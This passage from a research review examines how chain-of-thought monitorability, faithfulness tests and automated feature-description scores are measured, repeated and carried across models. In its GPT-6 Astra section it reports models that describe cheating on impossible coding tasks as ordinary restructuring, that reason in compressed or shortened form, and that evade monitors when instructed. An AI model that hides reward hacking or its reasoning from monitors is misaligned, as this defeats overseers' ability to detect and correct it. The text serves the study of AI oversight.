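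When Xiong and colleagues added a final stage of instruction-following data, Qwen3-4B's peak score rose from 0.542 to 0.639 and the smaller model's from 0.420 to 0.566. With the added stage, the models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, which may account for part of the gain. Two developers who both use reinforcement learning could still end up with quite different chains of thought if they chose different data.

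Greater ability doesn't explain the gains, since task performance correlated only weakly with monitorability, positively or negatively depending on the model and subject. Higher monitorability came with less varied responses, more attention to the prompt, and often less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Attention weights are weak evidence about what a model computes, but this pattern would make sense if the models mentioned hints more because they drew more on the prompt, without relying more on their written reasoning.

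Other studies are less encouraging. Young reports that in Chen and others' experiments, reinforcement learning improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Han and others (2026) found that training with verifiable rewards lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Because the results are so mixed, knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning is not enough to predict whether a new model's reasoning will be more or less informative.

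### Deleting steps from 16 models' reasoning

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, make the much stronger claim that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes models use their chains of thought at all. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and measured necessity, the share of deletions that changed the answer. They also presented each sentence alone and measured sufficiency, the share of sentences that were enough to recover the original answer. Reasoning that the model really uses should have high necessity and low sufficiency.

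| Model | Basu and Chakraborty's label | Necessity, sentiment | Sufficiency, sentiment | Necessity, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | RL-trained | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | RL-trained | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | Thinking, not RL-trained | 6.4% | 68.0% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | Thinking, not RL-trained | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | General-purpose | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% |
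| GPT-OSS-120B | General-purpose | 0.3% | 98.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% |

The labels in the second column are doubtful. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode and that they classified it by its behaviour, which the label is supposed to explain. Young lists both GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 as trained with reinforcement learning. If GPT-OSS-120B were moved to the first group, necessity on sentiment within that group would range from 0.3% to 88.3%. The label for the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is also questionable, because R1 has 671 billion parameters and the smaller versions are presumably models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output.

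Ability is a second confound, as it was for early answering, because weaker models may depend more on their written steps. Models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters averaged 55% necessity on maths, and Nemotron-Ultra reached 88.7% but got only 43% of answers right.

The sentiment results for o4-mini are also odd, because it recovered the original label from a single sentence only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing between positive and negative would recover it about half the time. The model may often have returned no usable label, which the test could have counted as a changed answer. The claim that Kimi-K2.5 can't function without written reasoning has a similar problem, since it rests partly on the model's 0% accuracy when asked for the sentiment directly. Basu and Chakraborty tried three formats to rule out a formatting problem, but a lack of reasoning alone should leave a model near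 50%.

There is also direct evidence against treating high necessity as a sign of faithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues compared several metrics, including a similar step-removal score, with human annotations. On 633 chains of thought from two small models, the score's AUROC was 0.349, well below chance, so it tended to rank unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a made-up justification no longer works without it. A language model they prompted to judge the same kind of text did much better, with an AUROC of 0.782 on the full set of annotations.

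Basu and Chakraborty's results are decent evidence that models differ greatly in how they respond to deleted text, but they don't show that reinforcement learning causes the difference.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It mainly compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, using the suite by Guan and others. The monitor received the chain of thought alone, the model's actions and final outputs alone, or everything.

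The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths when it was given only the chain of thought. It also did worse on Astra when it was given everything. It did better on Astra when it was given only actions and outputs, partly because Astra's final answers cited the planted information more often in two of the tests.

Most of the fall came from shorter reasoning. Astra wrote less at the same effort setting, and its chain of thought was more often empty or nearly so. The result therefore depends on whether the evaluator holds effort or length constant. At the medium effort setting, which reflects how people use the models, Astra scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, which is a closer test of whether the text itself is less informative, the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer and largely closed on three tests.

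The gap didn't close on two other tests. In one, about patients' opinions on health questions, the planted opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. The same thing happened in the algebra problem, where the model derived B without mentioning the hint.

OpenAI's review of individual cases also found some faults in the measurement. On impossible coding tasks, where the only way to pass is to cheat, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the constraint. At short lengths, the monitor missed more of Astra's cases, mostly because of its threshold for flagging a case. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so it shared a style of reasoning with one of the two models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra writes in a more compressed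 style, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. A monitor adapted to that style might narrow the gap between the two models.

#### Why Astra writes less

Astra can do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without a chain of thought. AISI tested models on competition maths problems under this condition and measured, in minutes, the difficulty at which each model succeeds half the time. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6, though AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Because Astra needs less written reasoning, it can leave less for a monitor to read.

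OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing it all in lowercase. High controllability makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, because a model that can shape it on request might also shape it for other purposes. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as Astra, reached only 23.2%, so a new generation doesn't always bring a large rise.

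Astra's controllability rose markedly during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that its training didn't directly reward or penalise the chain of thought to any significant extent. The rise correlates with improvement in what Astra can do without written reasoning.

Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI instructed the models to do so. The card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further decline in some tests.

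#### Recurrent depth

Just before Astra's release, *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Such a model sends its activations through some of the same layers more than once before it produces a token, and none of this extra processing appears as text. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer transformer that goes through layers 2 and 3 three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. Each token therefore gets eight layers of processing from four layers of weights.

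OpenAI has not clearly confirmed the design. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues responded that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which sounds like an admission that there is some looping. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'* notes that Pachocki called the report "confused" but didn't deny it. He promised more details of the architecture later. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* states as fact that OpenAI changed the architecture to allow more computation before each token, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, was still treating the matter as a rumour on 9 September. Recurrent depth in Astra is best described as widely reported and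 partly acknowledged, with its extent undisclosed.

Pachocki's main defence is that Astra's depth of computation per token is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, looping has added no more hidden processing than somewhat more ordinary layers would have. Raschka argues that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress visible reasoning. It may let a model write fewer steps, but so would making the model larger. Several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies could use many more loops.

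It is unknown how much recurrent depth contributed to the fall in monitorability. The system card says OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the change in controllability, which is a different measurement. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to more intelligent models rather than the architecture.

These two explanations are hard to separate. If looping lets Astra compute more before each token, it would make the model more capable without written reasoning, and that ability would shorten the chain of thought. The architecture would then have lowered monitorability by raising capability. To measure how much the loops contributed, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without them and compare their reasoning on the same tasks.

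## Repeating an evaluation after models, access and judges have changed

When OpenAI compared Astra's chain of thought with GPT-5.6 Sol's, it could run both models, read their raw reasoning and use the same monitor for both. An outside researcher who tries to repeat a published evaluation a year or two later may find that the developer has withdrawn the model, the public interface returns too little for the test, and the language model that did the scoring is no longer available.

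### Withdrawn models

The best-known loss is Codex, a model based on GPT-3 that wrote program code. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, according to AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. AI Snake Oil found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and thought this was an undercount. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes a later promise to keep supporting Codex for researchers, but they had to apply for access, which OpenAI offered only for a limited time.

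Switching to a newer model doesn't solve the problem. AI Snake Oil points out that if the result fails to appear there, nobody can tell whether the original study was wrong or the two models differ. *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2023) compared how Codex and GPT-3.5 explained the faults in 150 student programs, and found that GPT-3.5 did better in most respects. By the time the study appeared in August 2023, OpenAI had closed general access to Codex and was recommending GPT-3.5 instead, so anyone repeating the Codex tests on the recommended model would have used one that the study had found to behave differently.

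When an evaluation is repeated, a new model with the same accuracy as the original isn't necessarily a safe replacement. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence from Bogaert and others that models with similar accuracy can give substantially different explanations for their decisions.

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and possibly only two weeks for previews. It plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It announced the January closures three months ahead, half the six-month minimum. The dated August 2025 version of GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when it shuts down.

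These closures also remove parts of evaluations other than the target. GPT-5, for example, was the investigating agent in Minder and colleagues' tests on model organisms. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base model, so any model organism that researchers made through its fine-tuning service will disappear. They won't be able to make a replacement there after January 2027, when OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers.

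In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It listed limits on research into past models among the downsides of retiring them. But it didn't promise access, since the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. Claude Opus 3 is an exception so far. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paid users, and to others on request through its API (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). The company hasn't committed to doing the same for every later model. Once a Claude model is no longer available, an old evaluation of it could be repeated using the stored weights, but only if Anthropic decides to run the model again.

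### Different results under the same name

Many OpenAI models have both a plain name, such as gpt-5, and a dated one, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which refers to a fixed version. Others, such as chatgpt-4o-latest, never had a dated version, so researchers who used one can't identify exactly which version they tested. OpenAI also reused the name "Codex" in 2025 for a different kind of product, a software engineering agent.

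Developers' own documents have this problem too. In the Astra system card, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch. The same product name can therefore refer to different checkpoints in two system cards.

Identical weights can give different activations if the code that runs them differs. In 2023, OpenAI published descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, and a few months later it found a bug in how it had run the model. According to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the researchers had used an optimised version of GELU, the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation, instead of GPT-2's original one. The model behaved almost the same, but the activations that they had used to write and score the descriptions were different. The bug would hardly have affected a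 test based on GPT-2's text, but it did affect white-box tests that used the activations directly.

Results also vary between identical runs, which is why Herrewijnen and colleagues caution against relying on a single one. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it.

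A single run of a hint test cannot show whether a model's explanations acknowledge the hint unpredictably or only on certain questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model has a 60% chance of acknowledging the hint on each one. Two complete runs would differ by ten percentage points or more about one time in six. If another model always acknowledges the hint on 60 of the questions and never on the other 40, its two runs would agree exactly. One run of either model would give a score of around 60%, so only repeated runs would reveal the difference.

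### What the interface returns

A developer can keep a checkpoint available and still make an evaluation impossible to repeat by withholding token probabilities or the raw chain of thought. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing. The consequences differ between tests:

| Test | What the evaluator needs | What is possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlational Counterfactual Test | The target's token probabilities | The phi-CCT, which uses only changes of answer |
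| Hint test | The raw chain of thought | A search for acknowledgments in the final answer |
| Early answering | The raw chain of thought, and a way to make the model continue from a shortened version | A comparison of answers with and without reasoning, if the user can switch reasoning off |
| Monitorability from reasoning | The raw chain of thought | Monitoring of actions and final outputs |
| Probes, sparse autoencoders, relevance propagation | Weights or activations | No equivalent |
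| Normalized Simulatability Gain | Answers and explanations | The full test |

The substitutes measure something different, even when researchers report them under the same name. For example, Young found a gap between chains of thought and final answers in the hint test.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in ordinary benchmarks. Many of these compare the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers. Without the probabilities, evaluators have to let the model write an answer and then extract it from the text, so the score also depends on the prompt's format and the extraction rule. Some models have never been public. The developers of the first Llama model couldn't run Google's PaLM, so they had to copy their comparison figures from its technical report. Outsiders are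 in a similar position with any monitorability result based on reasoning text that only the developer can read.

### How a language model scores a description

Lack of access can also force researchers to change the judge, as happened early in the development of automated feature description. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the usual procedure at OpenAI. It works for single neurons and for the features of a sparse autoencoder:

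1. Run the target model on many texts and keep the excerpts on which the feature is most active. Bills and colleagues used five excerpts of 64 tokens each, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).
2. Show these excerpts and their activations to a language model, the explainer, which writes a description such as "legal clauses".
3. Give the description to another language model, the simulator, which predicts how active the feature will be on each token of some further texts.
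4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$ over all tokens $t$, where a bar marks an average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 5, 10 and 0, the score is 0.87. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 would score a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale.

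GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator in the GPT-2 study, where very few neurons scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI reported that more capable explainers raised the average score, though GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that scores fell considerably for larger target models. A lower score on a new generation could therefore mean that its neurons are harder to describe or that the explainer hasn't improved as much as the target model.

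Later studies kept the procedure but changed the models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write descriptions but GPT-3.5 to simulate activations. The scoring needs the simulator's token probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface returned for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used GPT-4o mini for both. All three studies report a correlation as their explanation score, but differences between their scores could come from the explainer, the simulator, the sample of texts or the features.

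A high score never proved that a description was right. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron GPT-4 had described was active on all the texts its description covered and no others, and whether changing the neuron's activation changed how the model handled the concept. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

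### Steady averages and unstable rankings

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these scores change when the feature stays the same and only the evaluation changes. They used sparse autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with around 250 features per experiment. They varied four things: the collection of texts (the corpus), the random draw of texts on which the feature was active, the explainer, and the wording of the description.

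Besides simulation, they tested three scores. In *detection*, the judge reads the description and decides which texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Purity* measures whether the strongest activations occur only on texts about the described concept.

Average scores changed fairly little. Across four corpora, the average on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 for simulation and from 0.66 to 0.69 for detection. But an average can stay the same while individual features' scores change. If one feature scores 0.9 and another 0.4, and a new draw swaps their scores, the average is 0.65 both times.

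To detect this, van der Ben and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

A value near 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the evaluation changes. Values below 0.5 are regarded as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores agree less than expected by chance. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

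| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description usually changed the scores little, except in fuzzing. Drawing new texts from the same corpus had a much larger effect. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. With 250 features, two such lists would share an average of 0.4 features by chance, and most pairs of lists would share none. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features for a steering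 experiment may be choosing almost at random.

Changes between corpora are harder to interpret, because a feature for program code may deserve a high score on GitHub and a low one on Wikipedia. But such specialised features are unlikely to explain why the top features also changed between the Pile and C4, which van der Ben and colleagues treat as similar collections of general web text.

The intraclass correlation can be low because the noise is large, or because the features are all about equally easy to describe, which leaves few lasting differences to find. The instability therefore undermines rankings, which need both real differences and little noise, but it doesn't show that every individual score is worthless. It also undermines comparisons between types of sparse autoencoder. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the type of autoencoder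 for less than 7%.

The study used one judge throughout, Gemini Flash, so it can't show what effect a new judge would have. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recalculated fuzzing scores for 500 features of GPT-2 small from results stored on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an average accuracy of 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.812, a gap of about five points between judges on features of the same model. Changing the judge also changed the ranking of models in Young's hint tests, and Mayne and colleagues used five predictors partly for this kind of reason.

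Changing the judge can't fix a description based on too narrow a sample. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether features of Gemma 3 27B, all with labels that described a meaning, responded to the same sentence in other forms. They missed Serbian versions up to four times as often as versions in the languages used to select them. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic script more often than the same text in Latin script. The pattern was the same whether Claude Sonnet or Gemini Flash Lite wrote the labels. Repeating an evaluation on similar English text would confirm such a label without revealing where it fails.

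### Scoring without reading the explanation

Chen also found that a judge could do well on Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests without reading the description. The examples that activate a feature are usually 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation in the middle. With active and inactive examples counted equally, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

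The first figure depends on which tokens were marked. Neuronpedia had stored the texts, the activations and the judges' verdicts, but not these positions, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on the inactive examples are placed at random instead, the rule scores 88.0% and no longer clearly beats the language models. The main finding still holds, because a rule that only counts the marks scores 96.9% and doesn't depend on their uncertain positions.

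The GPT-2 neuron study's data have a similar flaw, because OpenAI's files list each neuron's most active texts first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity in the first five texts reached a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen chose that rule after seeing the data, which probably inflates its correlation somewhat.

In the few stored fuzzing examples where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models' answers rarely matched it, so these results don't show that the models used this rule. But an accuracy of 84% is less impressive when a rule that ignores the explanation can do better, and a new judge might learn to use the same pattern. Chen recommends reporting every score next to that of the best such rule and checking that the score falls sharply when the explanations are shuffled among features.

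### Scores in published reports

Someone who can't rerun an old model may not be able to compare its published scores with those of a newer one. In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that safety benchmark scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change. Such details can change quickly. Within three weeks of publishing the card, OpenAI had corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark after finding a faulty configuration, updated some of its alignment tests and removed a chart comparing metrics because it thought the chart might confuse readers. It also dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored close to the maximum.

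The choice of test items can also make a new model look better. OpenAI built one set of attacks to defeat earlier models and notes that lower scores for those models are therefore expected. The Counterfactual Test has the same bias if its editor was trained against an older model.

Small differences in the prompt can matter as much as the model. Biderman and colleagues tested the same models on the same science questions in two common formats. Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 81.3% when they switched format, while GPT-NeoX 20B's fell from 38.0% to 26.6%. Since the effect can go in opposite directions, adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct published scores for a difference in format.

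*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well scores carry over between model generations when the procedure stays fixed. It used trustworthiness benchmarks covering truthfulness, fairness and safety, and did not test explanations. Three successive generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, in three prompt formats.

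Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one model generation to the next. To estimate how much scores would change by chance, Fan and colleagues simulated generations with the same underlying success rate, and these differed by an average of 2.2 points. Nearly half of the observed changes were declines. Qwen's truthfulness score rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.

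The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, so the eight-point figure shouldn't be applied to other models. Fan and colleagues didn't keep the answers to individual questions, so nobody can check from their data whether a model with a stable score was still getting the same questions right. The audit is indirect evidence about explanations. It shows that the behaviour to be explained can change a lot within a product line, but explanation scores could change by more or less.

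### What to record, and what open weights solve

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a short checklist for automated descriptions, and Fan and colleagues recommend recording the exact checkpoint and the date. Combined with the failures described above, their advice suggests that a repeatable report needs at least the following:

- **Target:** the dated version or a hash of the weights, the date of the test, the software version, the numerical precision and the temperature.
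- **Inputs:** the full prompts, the corpus, how the researchers sampled from it, and how many independent draws and runs they made.
- **Access:** whether they had token probabilities, and whether they read the raw chain of thought or a summary.
- **Judge:** its exact version, its instructions, the threshold for a positive verdict, and the score of a simple rule that never reads the explanation.
- **Results:** every output and verdict, together with the details of each test item, such as which tokens had marks.

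The individual results are probably the most valuable item because they remain useful after the models are no longer available. In 2026, Chen could reassess GPT-4's work on GPT-2 neurons because OpenAI had published GPT-4's token-by-token predictions. A new judge can likewise rescore an old chain of thought. But stored text is not enough for questions that require a new experiment, such as what the model would have said if a particular word had been missing.

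Researchers need a model's weights to run new experiments. Developers can't withdraw a researcher's copy of an open model, change it under the same name, or hide its token probabilities and reasoning. However, software differences like the one that changed GPT-2's activations can still occur, and large models need expensive hardware. Fan and colleagues ran all their models at reduced precision to save memory, which may have affected the scores. Results from an open model also may not hold for a closed one.

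Evaluations of open models often use closed judges. Pythia and Apertus are open, but van der Ben and colleagues scored them with Gemini Flash and used GPT-4o mini as one of the explainers. An open judge would avoid this dependence but would be somewhat less accurate. On texts that Chen cut at random positions to remove the clue in the middle, an open simulator with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. A commercial model, Jev, scored 0.331 and 0.013. The open simulator clearly used the descriptions, though less well than Jev did, and later researchers can run it again.

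## Which findings carry over from one model to another

Open weights let researchers repeat an old experiment on the original model. But most readers of an old result want to apply it to a newer model, which requires some reason to think the two models work alike.

### What counts as the same mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds that the first attention head in layer 3 of a model looks back at the previous token. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the first head in layer 3 of another model needn't do the same, even if both models have the same architecture and training data. The researcher can only hope to find some other property of the head again. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond:

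- *Functional:* they do the same job, wherever they are in the model.
- *Developmental:* they appear at a similar point in training, for instance after two billion tokens.
- *Positional:* they sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- *Relational:* they connect to other components in the same way.
- *Configurational:* they occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations.

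Trott thinks function is probably the only criterion that is strictly necessary. The others strengthen the case that two mechanisms are the same and help describe how they differ. Induction heads meet several of the criteria. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it, so after "Mary Smith" has appeared in a text, the head predicts "Smith" the next time it sees "Mary". Researchers have found these heads in models of various sizes, at similar relative depths and similar points in training. The heads also correspond in their relations to other components, because they work with a second head that attends to the previous token.

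Trott tested timing and position on heads of this second, simpler kind. The models were Pythia transformers with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, all trained on the same data. Each size came in nine versions with different random seeds. For each head $h$, Trott measured the average attention from each token to the one before it, in sentences of $n$ tokens:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

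A head that puts 80% of its attention on the preceding token scores 0.8. Trott took the highest score in each model at 16 points in training. In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads tended to appear around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations probably overstate the agreement, since any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence of agreement. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

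The head's position was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the head formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and there was little agreement in relative depth across model sizes. So the layer and head labels in a circuit diagram may not carry over even to a model that differs only in its random seed.

Trott didn't check whether the heads influence the models' predictions, so the study doesn't establish functional correspondence. Trott also deliberately chose an easy case, with a simple behaviour and closely related models. Models from different developers differ in far more ways.

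### Carrying a direction through a map

A probe or steering direction is a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of a model's activations. Another model may have a different number of coordinates, and they won't mean the same things, so researchers have to translate the direction before using it there. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes the usual approach of fitting a transformation from one model's activations to the other's. If a very simple transformation works, researchers take this as evidence that the two models encode information similarly.

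Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether a translated direction still does its job. They used 11 instruction-trained models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs of a source model and a target model. For each pair, they ran both models on the same prompts and collected activations at the last token, from layers at the same relative depth. With the source's activations as the rows of $X$ and the target's as the rows of $Y$, both centred on zero, they found the matrix $W$ that minimises

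$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The first term penalises errors in predicting the target's activations, and the second keeps the entries of $W$ small. This procedure, called ridge regression, needs no labels.

One of the tools they carried was a correctness direction. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right answer, then averaged the differences to get the direction. An answer's score is how far its activation lies along this direction, and the highest-scoring answer is the prediction. Another tool was a sentiment probe built from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

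They measured success on the questions by recovery:

$$R = \frac{E_{carried} - E_{none}}{E_{native} - E_{none}}$$

Here $E_{native}$ is the target's accuracy with a direction built from its own labelled activations, and $E_{none}$ is its accuracy when it ranks the answers by their probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B's own direction raised its accuracy from 34% to 78%. A carried direction that reached 67% would have a recovery of $33/44$, or 75%.

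The table gives averages over all suitable pairs. ARC is a set of school science questions. The last column shows plain accuracy, and the targets' own probes averaged 89.5% on that measure.

| Prompts used to fit the map | ARC recovery | TruthfulQA recovery | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts of the tool's own kind | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
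| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Maths word problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| (Random direction, no map) | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

A negative recovery means that answers chosen using the direction were less accurate than those the target chose without it. Random directions did badly everywhere, as did random source directions passed through the map, so the gains depend on the particular direction. The choice of prompts also mattered a great deal. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but recovery on ARC was only 16%. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer, whereas the map was fitted only on questions.

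#### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues turned this observation into a score that needs no labels from the target. Along some directions the source's activations vary a lot across the map's training prompts, and along others hardly at all. If $s_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$, ridge regression in effect multiplies the tool's component $a_i$ in that direction by $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$. This factor is close to 1 where the prompts vary a lot and 0 where they don't vary. The coverage score is the length of the tool that remains after this shrinking, divided by its original length:

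$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2 \left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

Suppose a tool has components 0.6 and 0.8, with corresponding factors 0.99 and 0.2. Its coverage is about 0.62. If new prompts raise the second factor to 0.9, coverage rises to about 0.93. On ARC, adding unlabelled answers raised average coverage from 0.58 to 0.83.

Over thousands of runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. For the sentiment probe, coverage correlated at 0.45 with accuracy relative to the target's own probe. But when the training prompts stayed the same, coverage was usually a poor predictor of which pairs of models would do well. Low coverage is therefore a useful warning that a finding may not carry over, but a finding can still fail to carry over when coverage is high.

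Armstrong and colleagues also proved that, if the two models are linearly related on the relevant prompts, the expected angle $\theta$ between the carried tool and the target's own tool satisfies $\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $\kappa \ge 1$ depends on the pair of models. At ARC's coverage of $c = 0.83$, the bound allows an angle of up to 34 degrees in the best case ($\kappa = 1$) and any angle once $\kappa$ reaches 1.8. The proof therefore explains why coverage should help, but the evidence that the tools work comes from the experiments.

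Narrow coverage in the training prompts may also explain some earlier failures. A map fitted on one subject typically predicts the target model's activations on other subjects worse than always guessing their average would, but the problem mostly disappeared when Armstrong and colleagues added those subjects to the training prompts. They also cite a 2026 study by Syed in which a direction for misaligned behaviour, mapped between model families, changed behaviour about as much as random directions did. They didn't repeat that experiment, so it is unclear whether better coverage would have helped.

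#### What the carried tools are worth

Transferring a direction has a modest practical benefit for anyone who has labelled data. On ARC, a direction transferred using 200 unlabelled questions helped about as much as one built in the target model from 25 labelled questions. The source model also has to be good enough. Every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more on ARC, but recovery from the two smallest ranged from −25% to 89%. Those two models had little benefit to transfer, because their own correctness directions had barely improved their performance on ARC or had made it worse.

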